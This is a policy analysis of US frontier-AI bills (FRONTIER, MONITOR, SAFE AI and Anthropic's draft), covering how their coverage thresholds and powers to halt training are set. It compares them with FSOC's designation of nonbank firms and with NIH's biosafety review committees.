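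Hashim and colleagues compare what officials could do to a model, but not the thresholds for coverage or the procedure for changing them. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 covers both in detail. Congress would have set the thresholds, and a single official could have raised but never lowered them. The bill's expert panels would have had no say in the thresholds.

### From the June draft to the July bill

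The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to publish safety frameworks, according to the news site ArcaMax. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

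Most of the criticism was about the draft's override of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet but said it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed this override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, made a similar objection in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

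The draft also had a gap in its scope. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, pointed out that a company with plenty of capital but no sales could train frontier models without having any obligations under the draft. The post gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up reportedly worth $32 billion.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They replaced the revenue test with three tiers.

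### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the duties of each tier. A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious safety incidents |
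| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which can see its records at any time |

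The Canary Institute's post puts about five companies in the top tier. The financial tests include a developer's affiliates and count spending regardless of how the developer accounts for it. The rolling 36-month period ends on the first day of each month, so a company can move up a tier mid-year.

Suppose the bill has been law for over a year, and a start-up has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years, including a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It has sold nothing, so it is in the bottom tier. Then it starts selling access to its model, and on 1 July its revenue over the previous 36 months is $51 million. It is now a large frontier developer and has 90 days, until 29 September, to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Under California's SB 53, it would not face the heavier duties until its revenue exceeded $500 million in a single year.

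The July bill therefore applied to rich start-ups much earlier, and it covered every developer above the compute threshold to some extent. But a developer had to meet both the spending and revenue tests to move to a higher tier. A company that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would have stayed in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If the purpose is to find companies capable of building dangerous models, spending is the better test, and the revenue test mostly lets some of those companies avoid the stricter duties.

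### A threshold that could only go up

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could have raised the compute threshold or any of the money thresholds by regulation. The bill gave this official a procedure and a test:

- The Under Secretary would propose the change and take public comments, as agencies do for ordinary rules.
- The new threshold had to be the one best suited to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to leave out the rest.
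- The change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule.
- At least every two years, the Under Secretary had to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident had to involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

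This power would have been more constrained than the one Raimondo had under Executive Order 14110, which contained no criteria for a new threshold. A court could have set aside an increase that ignored the statutory test. However, only Congress could have lowered the threshold, even if the test supported doing so. The test included advances in algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability to a third. A model that once took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. The Under Secretary might conclude that the law ought to cover that model, but could not have changed the threshold to include it.

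Anthropic asked California for the same one-way rule in 2024, to protect smaller developers from officials who might keep extending the law. The Canary Institute wants the opposite rule, under which the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would keep dangerous models covered, but as computing got cheaper the law would also cover more ordinary models, and only Congress could exempt them. Letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions would be better than either rule, if the official had to publish reasons and give developers time to prepare.

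The Under Secretary would have had little independence. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed them without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provided no money for the office, according to the Canary Institute's post. A fixed term might not have helped much. According to the post, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. If so, the decision also weakens the case for a committee whose members could outlast a president.

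The bill provided for expert panels, each dealing with one or more catastrophic risks, which would have advised the Under Secretary on granting and revoking the licences of verification organisations. The experts would have helped decide who inspected the largest companies, but the thresholds determined which companies counted as the largest. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing inspectors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because this lets inspections keep up with the technology. The rules on coverage, however, could only be adjusted upwards.

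### A power to stop training, but no notice of it

The July bill would have covered a developer as soon as it started training a large enough model, but Rep. Trahan's office lists no pre-training report among the duties. From the registry, the Commerce Department would have learned who the large developers were and who owned them, but not what they were about to train. Bottom-tier developers would not have had to register, so the department might not have heard of one until it released a model or reported an incident.

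This is odd, because the Commerce Secretary could have stopped a training run. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could have suspended or restricted its development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.
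2. A final order needed a written finding and would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.
3. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and from there to the appeals court.

These are good protections for a developer, and no other federal official could have restricted a model on the same grounds. But the Secretary could not have stopped a dangerous training run without knowing about it. A verification organisation might have seen a very large developer's plans, and would have had to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. For other developers, the Secretary would have depended on incident reports, the press or an employee willing to talk. A one-page notice at the start of each large run would have filled this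 gap with almost no burden on developers.

The definitions might also have caused trouble. As in the 2023 executive order, a frontier model was one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that received an order halfway through a training run could have argued that its model had not yet crossed the threshold. The Secretary could have replied that the bill also covered developers that had "initiated the training". A court would probably have agreed with the Secretary, but the dispute would have taken time.

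### What the revision kept

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the regulator in the Commerce Department, the verification organisations and a power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three proposals. They do not say whether it also keeps the three tiers or the one-way power over the thresholds.

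The revision's clearest change is that it leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the other two proposals. The July bill would have displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

The revision makes a mistake about federal scope less serious. Under the July bill, an Under Secretary who raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations would have freed a developer at 5 × 10^26 from the federal duties, and California could not have imposed its own. If California's SB 53 stays in force, that developer still has to publish a report when it releases a model. The change may lose the bill political support, because Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revision.

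### The MONITOR Act's licence

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The bill goes further and would require developers of advanced models to get a licence before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's existing informal reviews.

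Officials would approve a model after training but before release, so the licence alone would not warn them of a training run. It would, however, make the law's scope matter much more, because a harmless model covered by mistake would stay off the market until officials approved it. Whoever sets that scope therefore needs public criteria, and developers need a quick way to contest a decision. The administration's present approach offers neither, so even an imperfect statute could leave developers better off.

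### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI draft

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs described it as a floor for the states, not a ceiling, and Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

Hashim and colleagues consider the resulting draft the strongest of the three, mainly because it goes well beyond reporting. It would let CAISSI, the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department (the draft uses its old name, CAISI), require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. The centre could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that it could, in effect, ban fully automated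 AI research.

Training compute is the most obvious input to limit. Suppose the centre allowed each company to double its largest training run every year. A company that had used 4 × 10^26 operations could use 8 × 10^26 the next year. Without the limit, it would have used 1.6 to 2 × 10^27 at the recent growth rate of four- to five-fold a year. A smaller rival at 10^26 could go only to 2 × 10^26, so its largest run would stay a quarter the size of the leader's for as long as both grew at the maximum rate. A single ceiling for everyone would let the rival catch up, but would hold back only the leaders at first. Choosing between these rules is not a technical question, because it means deciding how much competition to give up for safety.

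To enforce a compute limit in time, officials would have to know how large a training run would be before it started, or at least while it was under way. The power would therefore need something like a pre-training report. Capability limits would be harder to apply. A developer might exceed one in good faith, and the centre would then have to decide whether the company could use the finished model, even internally.

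This would give a small agency more influence over AI development than any threshold-setting body described so far. The centre is part of a cabinet department, so an administration that wanted faster development could tell it to set generous limits, and one that disliked a particular company could press for strict ones. A published formula that applied to every company would make favouritism harder, as would a requirement to seek public comment on changes.

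Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. At four- to five-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would by then be 8 to 11 times as big:

4^1.5 = 8 and 5^1.5 ≈ 11.2

Some delay is reasonable, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could place anyone inside a company. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, which would cover the worst cases. But a simple duty to report large training runs does not need 18 months of preparation. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed his order. Congress could put that duty into effect within a few months, and the reports would help officials plan the rest.

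### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wanted a much narrower power to block models. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and arise from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

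These figures match those in the July FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court before acting against a model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model could do to the developer, its users and the public.

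Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a bill displacing many state laws should at least create federal rules that could change over time. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model, so any stricter rule would have needed a new act of Congress.

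Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered these criticisms in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law, and promised to rewrite the part about state laws. He also said the company had taken the risk thresholds from California law and was open to changing them. He defended using courts to guard against abuse of the power to block models, and compared this to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, but agreed that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used".

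Mowshowitz replies that workplace dangers are limited, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government must be able to act before arguing its case. This position is stronger in a real emergency, because a judge with no background in AI might need days to understand the evidence, and a model can do a great deal of damage in that time. Anthropic's fear of abuse is also well founded, given that the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. But the July FRONTIER Act addressed that fear fairly well by limiting provisional orders to 45 days, requiring the Secretary to justify them and giving the developer access to a court.

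The draft might also have done little to protect Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it did not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could use export controls against the company again without going to court first.

### The state of play

None of these proposals is law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, was pressing in August for a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by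 17 September.

In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act still lacks such standards. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three current proposals, although Trahan says talks with Obernolte continue.

The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a bill would still need some Republican support in the Senate, where most legislation takes 60 of 100 votes. It would also need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The sponsors therefore have time to add a pre-training report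 and to let officials lower a threshold as well as raise it.

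## The US financial council that votes on which companies get extra supervision

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 and let its members vote to put a company under extra supervision if the company's failure could harm the whole US economy. They have done so four times, and none of the four companies is still under that supervision. The council has a record of decisions to judge, unlike California's Board of Frontier Models, which never met, and the EU's scientific panel, which has yet to issue an alert.

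The council's power covers "nonbank" financial companies, such as insurers and investment firms. Several such companies were among the first to fail in the 2008 crisis, as the legal scholar Jeremy Kress notes in *The Last SIFI*, an essay critical of the council's later decisions. A designated company is usually called a SIFI, short for "systemically important financial institution".

### Who votes, and what they consider

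The Treasury Secretary chairs the council. Eight of the other nine voting members run federal financial regulators, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The ninth is an insurance expert whom the president appoints for six years with the Senate's consent, according to regreport.info's *Council whittles down again ‘systemically important’ non-bank financial companies with Prudential de-designation* (2018). The council borrows most of its staff from its members' agencies.

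The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011) requires two-thirds of the council's members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, to vote for a designation. That means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. Lifting a designation requires the same majority, so the Secretary can block either step even if the other nine members support it.

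The council can designate a company if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its activities could do so by themselves. Members must weigh ten factors, which cover:

- the company's borrowing, other liabilities and off-balance-sheet exposures;
- its dealings with other large financial companies;
- how far households, businesses and governments, and poorer communities in particular, depend on it for credit;
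- what assets it holds, and whether it owns them or manages them for others;
- its size and mix of activities;
- how closely other regulators already supervise it.

The council can also consider other "risk-related factors" it finds appropriate. The law doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a company cannot calculate in advance whether it qualifies for designation. The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies and sets requirements for their capital, ready cash and risk management.

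The review that led to MetLife's designation worked like this:

1. The council applied the same numerical thresholds to a broad group of companies, using data that regulators or the public already had.
2. It looked more closely at the companies this picked out, still without telling them.
3. It notified a company that it was under review and invited evidence.
4. Members voted on a proposed designation. The company could ask for a hearing before the final vote, after which the council gave written reasons.
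5. The company could sue in a federal district court, which could cancel the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the council had not reasoned properly.

MetLife learned that it was under review on 16 July 2013. Over the next year its representatives met council staff 12 times and handed over more than 21,000 pages. The council proposed the designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and designated the company on 18 December, 17 months after the first notice. The vote was nine to one, with Roy Woodall, the insurance expert, voting against.

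### Four designations

The council gave similar reasons each time. If the company got into serious trouble, firms that had lent to it or traded with it could suffer losses, and it might have to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone else who held them. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) gives the dates of the designations:

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
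| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling; the government dropped its appeal in January 2018 |

GE Capital's case went roughly as Congress had hoped. The company shrank by more than half and relied much less on short-term loans, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic. It was the first to ask for release, according to Fortune's *GE deemed no longer too big to fail* (2016). Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" in the U.S. Treasury's announcement. The threat of continued supervision probably helped make a risky company safer, although General Electric also had business reasons for leaving finance.

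### Why MetLife won in court

Only MetLife sued (Paul, Weiss, 2016). In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the company's claim that it had too much foreign business to be eligible for designation. She accepted that a court must not replace the council's judgment with its own. But she found three faults in the council's reasoning and cancelled the designation.

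The council had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Three of them (size, links to other firms, and whether others could replace the company's services) measured how much damage its failure would do. The other three (debt, the risk of running out of cash, and existing supervision) measured how vulnerable it was to failing. In MetLife's case, the council used all six to measure damage and never assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and explains it, but the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed and so had no explanation to offer.

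Collyer also found that the council had not shown how trouble at MetLife would cause a crisis. The guidance required the council to find damage to markets severe enough to hurt the broader economy. The council had added up what others had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, and concluded that the holders "could sustain losses". Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The council did not estimate the losses, identify which institutions would have to react to them or explain how markets would then break down.

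The council had even refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could seize if MetLife did not pay. It argued that creditors would sell what they seized and push down prices for everyone else. That argument is reasonable, but the council could have estimated the losses. Suppose an insurer owes its creditors $10 billion and they hold $8 billion of collateral. If the collateral keeps its value, they can lose at most $2 billion. If a rush of sales cuts its price by a quarter, to $6 billion, they can lose $4 billion, and other owners of the same assets lose a quarter of their value too. Such estimates would be rough, but MetLife could have challenged the assumptions behind them.

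The third fault was that the council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost. Collyer applied that ruling because the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the council, refers to "appropriate" risk-related factors. She also reasoned that billions of dollars in new costs might make an insurer more likely to fail. This part of her decision is easier to dispute, since Congress listed ten factors and cost was not one of them. The Federal Reserve also had not yet written its standards for designated insurers, so nobody could have calculated the cost precisely.

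*MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* (Lambert, 2016) reports that Lew said he strongly disagreed with the ruling, and the government appealed. American Banker's *FSOC gives up effort to designate MetLife as SIFI* reports that the appeal judges seemed sympathetic to the council. But the Trump administration ended the appeal before they decided it, without the council having to find that MetLife had become safe. The ruling remains one district judge's opinion, which other judges are free to reject.

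### Judging predictions of rare disasters

The council had told MetLife that its reading of the law would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. For rare disasters this is a real difficulty. Prudential estimated that designation cost it $135 million a year in compliance. Suppose a financial crisis would cost the country $1 trillion:

$135 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400

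On those figures, designating Prudential was worth the compliance cost if it cut the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 1 in 7,400. No expert can reliably tell a reduction of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. So if members must show that the benefits exceed the costs, they can get almost any answer they want by adjusting an estimate that nobody can check.

Collyer's ruling did not require a calculation like this. She held the council to its promise to assess a company's vulnerability, and she wanted it to show the steps by which one company's distress could lead to a national crisis. Experts can set out those steps, with a range of losses for each, even if they cannot say how likely the first step is. Courts can reasonably ask for this without claiming to know more about finance than the regulators do.

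### New governments, new votes

The heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, all appointed under President Obama, voted against AIG's release in 2017, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI designation falls* (2017). The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission did not take part. Janet Yellen, whom Obama had put in charge of the Federal Reserve, supported the release, so the vote was not purely partisan. AIG had also shrunk by about 10% since its designation.

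Prudential's assets had grown 17% since 2013, and its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, had grown 37%. The council still voted unanimously to release the company from extra supervision, National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* reports. By then, Trump's choices had replaced two of the three members who had voted against releasing AIG. The council now expected fewer customers to cash in their policies in a crisis, so Prudential would have to sell fewer assets.

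Kress argues that this was illegal because the council's procedures promised to focus on "material changes" in the company or its markets, and the council had only changed its mind. But "focus" does not quite rule out a change of mind, and a council that finds a mistake should be able to correct it. Kress's criticism of the evidence is stronger. One of the council's three tests used the behaviour of AIG's customers in 2008, after the government had rescued the company with $85 billion. Another used small insurers that failed in the early 1990s, when markets were calm. The third came from a credit rating agency whose assumptions the council did not fully know.

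The council was also inconsistent about SRISK, a measure of how much capital a company would lack after a market crash. It had cited AIG's low score as a reason to release AIG. A year later, when Prudential had the third-highest score of any US financial company, the council dismissed the measure as unsuited to insurers. A court might have objected to this, as Collyer had objected to the MetLife decision, but the Dodd-Frank Act gives the right to sue to a designated company, not to members of the public who think the council has wrongly released one.

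The council's guidance has changed with the government as well, under the same statute:

| | 2012 (Obama) | 2019 (Trump) | 2023 (Biden) | 2026 proposal (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to regulate the risky activity across the industry before designating a company? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to fail? | Yes, as Collyer read it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
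| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The council published its latest proposal in the Federal Register (2026) in March. Under the proposal, before designating a company, the council would also identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the result as a longer and narrower path to designation. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three campaign groups object that the proposal would protect risky companies.

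Members voted unanimously to propose the change. They were still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers their September meeting, mentions votes only on the budget and the previous meeting's minutes.

No nonbank company is designated today. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has not added one in over a decade. It added none even under Biden, when it issued guidance that made designation easier. Changes of government therefore explain why the council released Prudential and dropped the MetLife appeal better than they explain the lack of new designations. The MetLife defeat and the work each case requires probably also discouraged members.

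### How far the comparison with AI goes

The council could examine MetLife's accounts and contracts, but a planned model does not exist yet. If an AI committee designated a planned model because of the harm it might do, the committee would have to explain how training it could lead to disaster, with much less evidence than the council had. Its decision would be easier to defend if it relied on facts that exist before training, such as planned compute or past spending. The council's first stage also relied on existing facts, and a reporting rule could consist of that stage alone, leaving judgments about individual models until they can be tested.

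A report is also far cheaper than designation. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that reporting would take each company about 330 hours a year. At $200 an hour that is $66,000, roughly one two-thousandth of what Prudential said it spent. A developer that thinks a committee has wrongly included it can therefore report first and object afterwards. Seventeen months of meetings and a hearing would make no sense for a form, but they make more sense when designation means a developer needs a licence or must follow a compliance programme, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

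Even then, the process would have to be much faster, because a review like MetLife's would end long after the training run finished. Designating developers instead of models would help, because one decision would cover all of that developer's later runs. The council similarly designates companies rather than each of their risky trades.

GE Capital got out of extra supervision by shrinking, which would be less reassuring in an AI developer. A lender that halves its size can usually do less damage to the economy, but a developer's training runs may shrink only because its methods have become more efficient. A committee should therefore ask for test results before it releases a developer on the grounds that its runs have shrunk.

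An AI committee would face two of the council's problems in almost the same form. A committee that publishes criteria has to follow them or openly revise them, so it should promise only analysis it can complete in the time available. And a two-thirds rule gives little protection against a change of government when the president chooses most of the voters and the chair has a veto.

The effect of that rule also depends on the default. No company gets extra supervision until the council's members vote to include it, so an administration that dislikes designation can avoid it by doing nothing. An AI law could reverse this by setting a default threshold in the statute, as SB 1047 did, and requiring a two-thirds vote to raise it or to exempt a developer.

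## Committees that review risky biology experiments before they begin

Since 1976, American biologists planning certain experiments have had to check whether they need permission, must give notice or can just start. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, issued the first rules with help from its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. A second, much more secretive group later reviewed research that could make dangerous germs deadlier or more contagious. Both groups gave advice, and they could review a project only if it was referred to them under some rule.

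### A committee that scientists asked for

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. For example, a scientist might put a human gene into a bacterium so that the bacterium makes insulin. The technique dates from 1972, and the scientists who used it were among the first to worry about it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments and asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. NIH did so on 7 October 1974, according to its *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*.

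Talbot's 1983 *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by an NIH official, describes how the membership of NIH's committee changed. The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976, at the committee's own suggestion, NIH added a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978, NIH expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or a related field. Each university's local biosafety committee needed at least two members from outside the university.

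In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. This single case suggests that lay members can judge a general rule if they have enough time, although they could hardly spend 75 hours on every experiment.

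The NIH committee never had the final say on the guidelines. From December 1978, changes worked like this:

1. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published for comment at least 30 days before a committee meeting.
2. The committee discussed it in public and voted on a recommendation.
3. An NIH official made the decision and published it.

NIH revised the guidelines about every three months between 1978 and 1982. By comparison, California's SB 1047 would have required yearly updates to its compute thresholds, and the July FRONTIER Act a review every two years. An advisory committee can evidently keep rules current if it meets often and an official acts promptly on its advice.

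### From prior approval to no notice at all

The first guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. At the lowest level, an ordinary hospital laboratory was enough. At the highest, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. By 2002 the guidelines had six categories, which appear in NIH's *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions* (2002):

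| What the scientist needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval from the local committee and the NIH Director, after review by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it |
| Approval from the local committee and NIH staff | Copying the genes for extremely powerful toxins, such as botulinum |
| Approval from two local committees, and completion of the Advisory Committee's review process before enrolling anyone | Putting recombinant DNA into people |
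| Approval from the local committee | Putting recombinant DNA into germs that cause human disease |
| Notice to the local committee on starting | Some work with incomplete virus genomes |
| Nothing | Buying genetically modified mice |

The closest equivalent to a pre-training report is the notice a scientist gives the committee when starting an experiment, without waiting for its approval. The categories depend mainly on the organism and the planned change, which a scientist knows beforehand. An AI developer also knows beforehand how much compute it plans to use, but compute is a much weaker guide to danger than the presence of botulinum toxin in an experiment.

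NIH relaxed the categories as evidence came in. At a 1977 workshop, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the bacterial strain used in most of the experiments, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The 1978 guidelines lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. In 1983, Talbot wrote that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones and no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

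An AI committee would find it harder to get such strong evidence for relaxing its rules. E. coli K-12 is much the same in every laboratory, so one finding applied to thousands of experiments. Newer AI models can do more with the same compute, so a finding about current models may not apply to later ones. A committee could still exempt training runs of a given size after many models trained at that size had been used without serious harm, but it would need to keep testing new ones.

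### How case-by-case review ended

By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the committee turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. It reviewed its first trial plan in 1989. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to authorise these trials. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approvals to the FDA, as NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records. After public comments, NIH decided to keep the committee as a forum to discuss new kinds of experiment, without the power to approve them.

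Under the 2002 guidelines, the committee saw every protocol, and a recommendation from three members could lead to a public review. According to a news item reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the committee received 50 to 100 protocols a year and chose about 20% of them for review, or about 10 to 20.

In 2016 NIH changed who made the selection. The local bodies that oversaw a trial now assessed whether it needed the national committee, as a fact sheet from NIH (2016) explains. Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, list the three criteria:

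- the protocol presented an unknown risk;
- it relied on results from a laboratory or animal model of unknown value;
- it used a delivery method whose toxic effects were little known.

The NIH Director could also send a protocol to the committee. About 1% of protocols then qualified for review. If NIH was still receiving 50 to 100 a year, that meant one review a year at most.

The new rule probably does not explain the whole drop. In 2013 an expert panel chaired by Gostin had found that much gene therapy was no longer new enough to need public review. However, the local bodies often belonged to the institutions that wanted to run the trials, and referring a trial meant delaying it. One commenter on NIH's later plans suggested that committee members might have chosen to review more protocols if given the chance.

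NIH (2019) ended the case-by-case reviews. It argued that they duplicated the FDA's work and that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. These were good reasons, but they depended on a regulator having legal authority over every trial. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI models, so closing an AI review committee would leave a larger gap in oversight.

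NIH turned the committee into a forum on new biotechnologies, which the government closed in 2025. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement for the guidelines. It would cover all biohazards, including natural germs, and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October.

### Enhanced pathogens and the 2017 framework

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a germ new abilities. Scientists do this research to help prevent pandemics, for instance by learning which mutations would let bird flu spread between people, but an accident could start one. During the pause the White House science office weighed the risks and benefits, and in January 2017 it published guidance for agencies on reviewing such experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Department of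 Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own framework later that year.

The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that could cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, from the HHS office for health emergencies, notes that natural germs did not count, however dangerous they were. A project reached the review group in four steps:

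1. A scientist applied for a grant, and NIH's peer reviewers judged the science.
2. The funding agency decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If so, it referred the project to HHS with an analysis of risks and benefits.
3. The HHS review group recommended whether to fund the project and whether to change any experiments.
4. The funding agency made the final decision.

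So the agency that was considering paying for the research also decided whether anyone outside the agency would review it.

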